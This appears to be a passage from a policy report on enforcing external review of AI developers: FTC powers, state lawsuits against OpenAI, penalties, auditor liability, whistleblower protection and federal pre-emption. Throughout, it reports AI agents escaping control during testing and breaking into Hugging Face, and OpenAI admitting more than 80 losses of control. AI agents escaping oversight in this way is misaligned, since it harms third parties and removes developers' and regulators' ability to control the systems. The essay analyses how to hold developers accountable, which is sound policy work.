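The FTC can act against unfair practices even when a developer has broken no promise, so it could use this power against a developer that promises little. But it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh, so the power is easiest to use after harm has occurred.

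The FTC has begun to explore both powers. A person familiar with its investigation said that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and would probably cover harm from agents that escape control, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and said he avoids "anthropomorphizing" the tools. On that view, a company could not excuse itself by blaming a rogue agent.

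In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A deception case would begin by comparing what the companies' marketing promised with what their safeguards did. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR. The FTC may be more interested in METR's evidence about the developers than in METR's own conduct, but either line of inquiry could make outside reviewers more careful about what they write down.

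### The cases brought so far

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Against whom | Legal basis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, public nuisance and other claims | Lawsuit |
| June | Commerce Department | Anthropic | Export controls | Suspended access to new models, for weeks |
| October | FTC | OpenAI and Anthropic | Unfair or deceptive practices | Demands for documents |
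| October | Eight states | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT |
| November | California | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Lawsuit over cyber incidents |

None of these actions began with a false certificate or a faulty external review. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint asks the court to hold Altman personally liable. A chief executive who could lose his own money has a stronger reason to question a certificate than one whose company would pay a fine of less than an hour's revenue.

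California's case is the closest to the subject of external review. Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of the complaint relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53 (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

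The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but failed to follow its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of every incident.

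OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with the state.

The dispute over documents supports the case for regular external review. A reviewer with a right to the incident records could have given the state a list of the 80 events before anyone went to court. METR's investigation could not do this because its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards. SB 53's reporting duty covers few incidents of this kind, and Newsom asked experts in his order whether the state should extend that duty to every loss of control.

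California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the disputed practices. Giving up the profits would remove the gain from a false statement once the state had proved its case. It wouldn't deter lying by itself, because a company that expects to escape discovery half the time would still expect to keep the profits half the time. Deterring lying also requires a penalty beyond the lost profits, unless discovery is certain.

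### From a deadline to a suspension

After a bad review, the regulator can usually begin by giving the company a deadline to correct the fault. If a reviewer finds that the monitor misses research models, for example, the company might have 30 days to connect them. The reviewer would then test the monitor again, because the company could otherwise report a correction it has not made. According to Mondaq, California's new law on AI auditors, AB 1405, requires their reports to set out remedies for any deficiencies, so a regulator there could check the company's corrections against the report.

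Publication puts pressure on the company through its customers and insurers. It can also reveal the weakness to attackers, so the details may have to be withheld until the company has fixed it. A short public statement that the company failed, with the date when the full summary will be published, would keep some of the pressure on the company without helping attackers.

Fines should cost a company more than it saves by delaying a correction. If delay saves the company $2 million a month, a fine of $100,000 a day would cost it about $3 million a month, while a single fine of $1 million would leave the delay profitable.

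Suspending a model can cost a company far more than any of these fines. If a company with $13 billion in yearly revenue earned half of it from one model, a 30-day suspension would cost it more than $500 million. But hospitals, programmers and public offices might also lose a tool they had built into their work, and security teams might lose one they use to find flaws before attackers do. A regulator that caused such disruption over a fault that later turned out to be minor would struggle to use the power again.

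The regulator would also face pressure from a government that wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. That may be one reason the restrictions of June 2026 were short. A company that knows officials are reluctant to suspend its most popular model has less reason to obey them, and the more people depend on the model, the less likely officials are to suspend it.

Smaller restrictions are more believable. A regulator could stop the company from adding customers, turn off one dangerous function, or limit the model to vetted users. It could be stricter with unreleased models, because suspending one mainly affects the company's own staff. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from that kind of internal work. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics of Anthropic's draft bill doubt anyone would ever use its power to block a model, because the legal test is so demanding. Anthropic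 has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

### When the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer who gives a dangerous model a clean report may have been careless, or may have worked carefully and still missed something. AB 1405 deals mainly with the reviewer's conduct. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work and must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from its register and refer the case to the Attorney General. From 2029, nobody in California may sell an audit covered by the law without registering.

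Letting victims sue a negligent reviewer would give it a stronger reason to be careful. But a reviewer might earn $1 million for assessing a model that could cause $1 billion of harm, and no small nonprofit could pay such damages or easily insure against them. Judges faced the same problem with accountants in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). New York's highest court declined to make accountants liable to everyone who relied on a negligent report, because it feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

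A law could distinguish between what a reviewer did and what it concluded. Reviewers can control whether they describe their tests honestly, so they should be fully liable if they claim to have run a test they skipped or hide that they were refused access. For careless work, the law could limit damages to several times the usual cost of a review and require insurance up to that amount. For an honest judgement that turned out to be wrong, losing future assignments is probably enough of a penalty. Heavier penalties would lead reviewers either to leave a market that is already too small or to condemn every model to protect themselves.

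### Protection in court for companies that accept review

California's SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the developer's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An article on Mondaq describes the exact meaning of this phrase as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

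Local Law 144 shows why some legal protection for review findings may be useful. Employers risked lawsuits if they published their audits and a much smaller fine if they didn't, so careful employers had a reason not to publish. Similarly, a developer that expects every finding to be used as evidence against it may choose a reviewer who finds little.

But protection can also make a poor review worth buying. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $20 million a year. If a clean audit persuaded courts to reject half of such claims, the developer would save an expected $10 million a year for a fee of about $1 million. It would save the same amount whether or not the audit improved the safeguards, so a developer that cared only about money would pick the reviewer most likely to produce a clean report.

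The Californian wording is a modest version of the idea, since a court can decide how little weight an audit deserves. If the audit report recommended a correction and the company ignored it, a victim's lawyer could also use the report against the company, as proof that it knew of the danger. These rules reward care as long as judges and juries consider what the audit covered, not just that it took place.

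A fuller defence in court would be justified only for a company that did not choose its own reviewer, gave the reviewer everything it asked for and corrected the faults it found. The audit should also have covered the model and the kind of harm in the lawsuit. The law could also waive fines for faults that a reviewer finds and the company repairs on time. This would encourage honest records and protect disclosure without taking compensation away from people the model had already harmed.

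### Whistleblowers and secret evidence

Employees can expose a false certificate that a reviewer misses, but SB 53 offers them little for doing so. Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can win only a court order and legal fees. If the law paid whistleblowers 18.5% of the fine, the share awarded in the MORSECORP case, they would receive at most $185,000 per violation, which is unlikely to compensate a senior AI researcher for a lost career. Fines would have to be much larger for such rewards to be adequate.

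The California State Assembly also records that amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protection. This change matters for external review because contractors often test models, and a reviewer working inside a developer is not its employee. A law that required review should protect contractors and reviewers who report to the regulator, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids them to do so.

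National security secrecy can also obstruct enforcement. A government tester may know only from classified information that a model can defeat a particular defence, and a state regulator's staff may lack the clearance to read the result. In a civil lawsuit, the federal government can ask the court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and the case may fail without it. A developer that works for the military could therefore be harder to hold to account than other developers. Reviewers with security clearances could reduce the problem by writing a short unclassified finding, such as that a required safeguard was missing, and putting the technical proof in a classified annex.

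### Federal law against state enforcement

Congress can pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws. The president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can direct federal lawyers to challenge it. Donald Trump signed an order in 2025 that aimed to block state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta's office says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic's draft would displace state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

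Pre-emption affects who enforces a rule as well as what the rule requires. The state lawsuits of 2026 rely largely on general laws about business practices and public nuisance, which a federal law limited to AI safety frameworks and audits might not pre-empt. If so, California could still sue a developer over a misleading statement but could not punish it for breaking its own framework. If the federal regulator was short of staff or unwilling to act, nobody would enforce the duty to follow the framework.

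Congress could set one set of rules and let more than one body enforce them. Federal law on children's online privacy already lets state attorneys general sue over breaches of the federal rules. Suppose the federal regulator would act on 20% of the false certificates that come to light and a state would act on 30%, independently of each other. At least one of them would then act on 44%. The drawback is that developers would face more lawsuits, though these would concern the same duties in every state.

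### Developers abroad

A foreign developer with no American office, staff or bank account can ignore an American fine. The EU partly solves this by requiring developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, a market that most companies want to keep. Neither measure can recall open weights that people have already downloaded, such as those of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

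A government could instead place the duty on domestic companies that host or sell the foreign model. Similarly, New York City regulated local employers because it had no power over software companies elsewhere. *Null Compliance* points out that the employers and their auditors usually lacked access to the software's inner workings and training data. An American cloud company that hosted Kimi K3 could run cyber tests on it and add a monitor for its own customers, but could not show a reviewer how Moonshot trained the model, who approved its release or whether anyone had objected.
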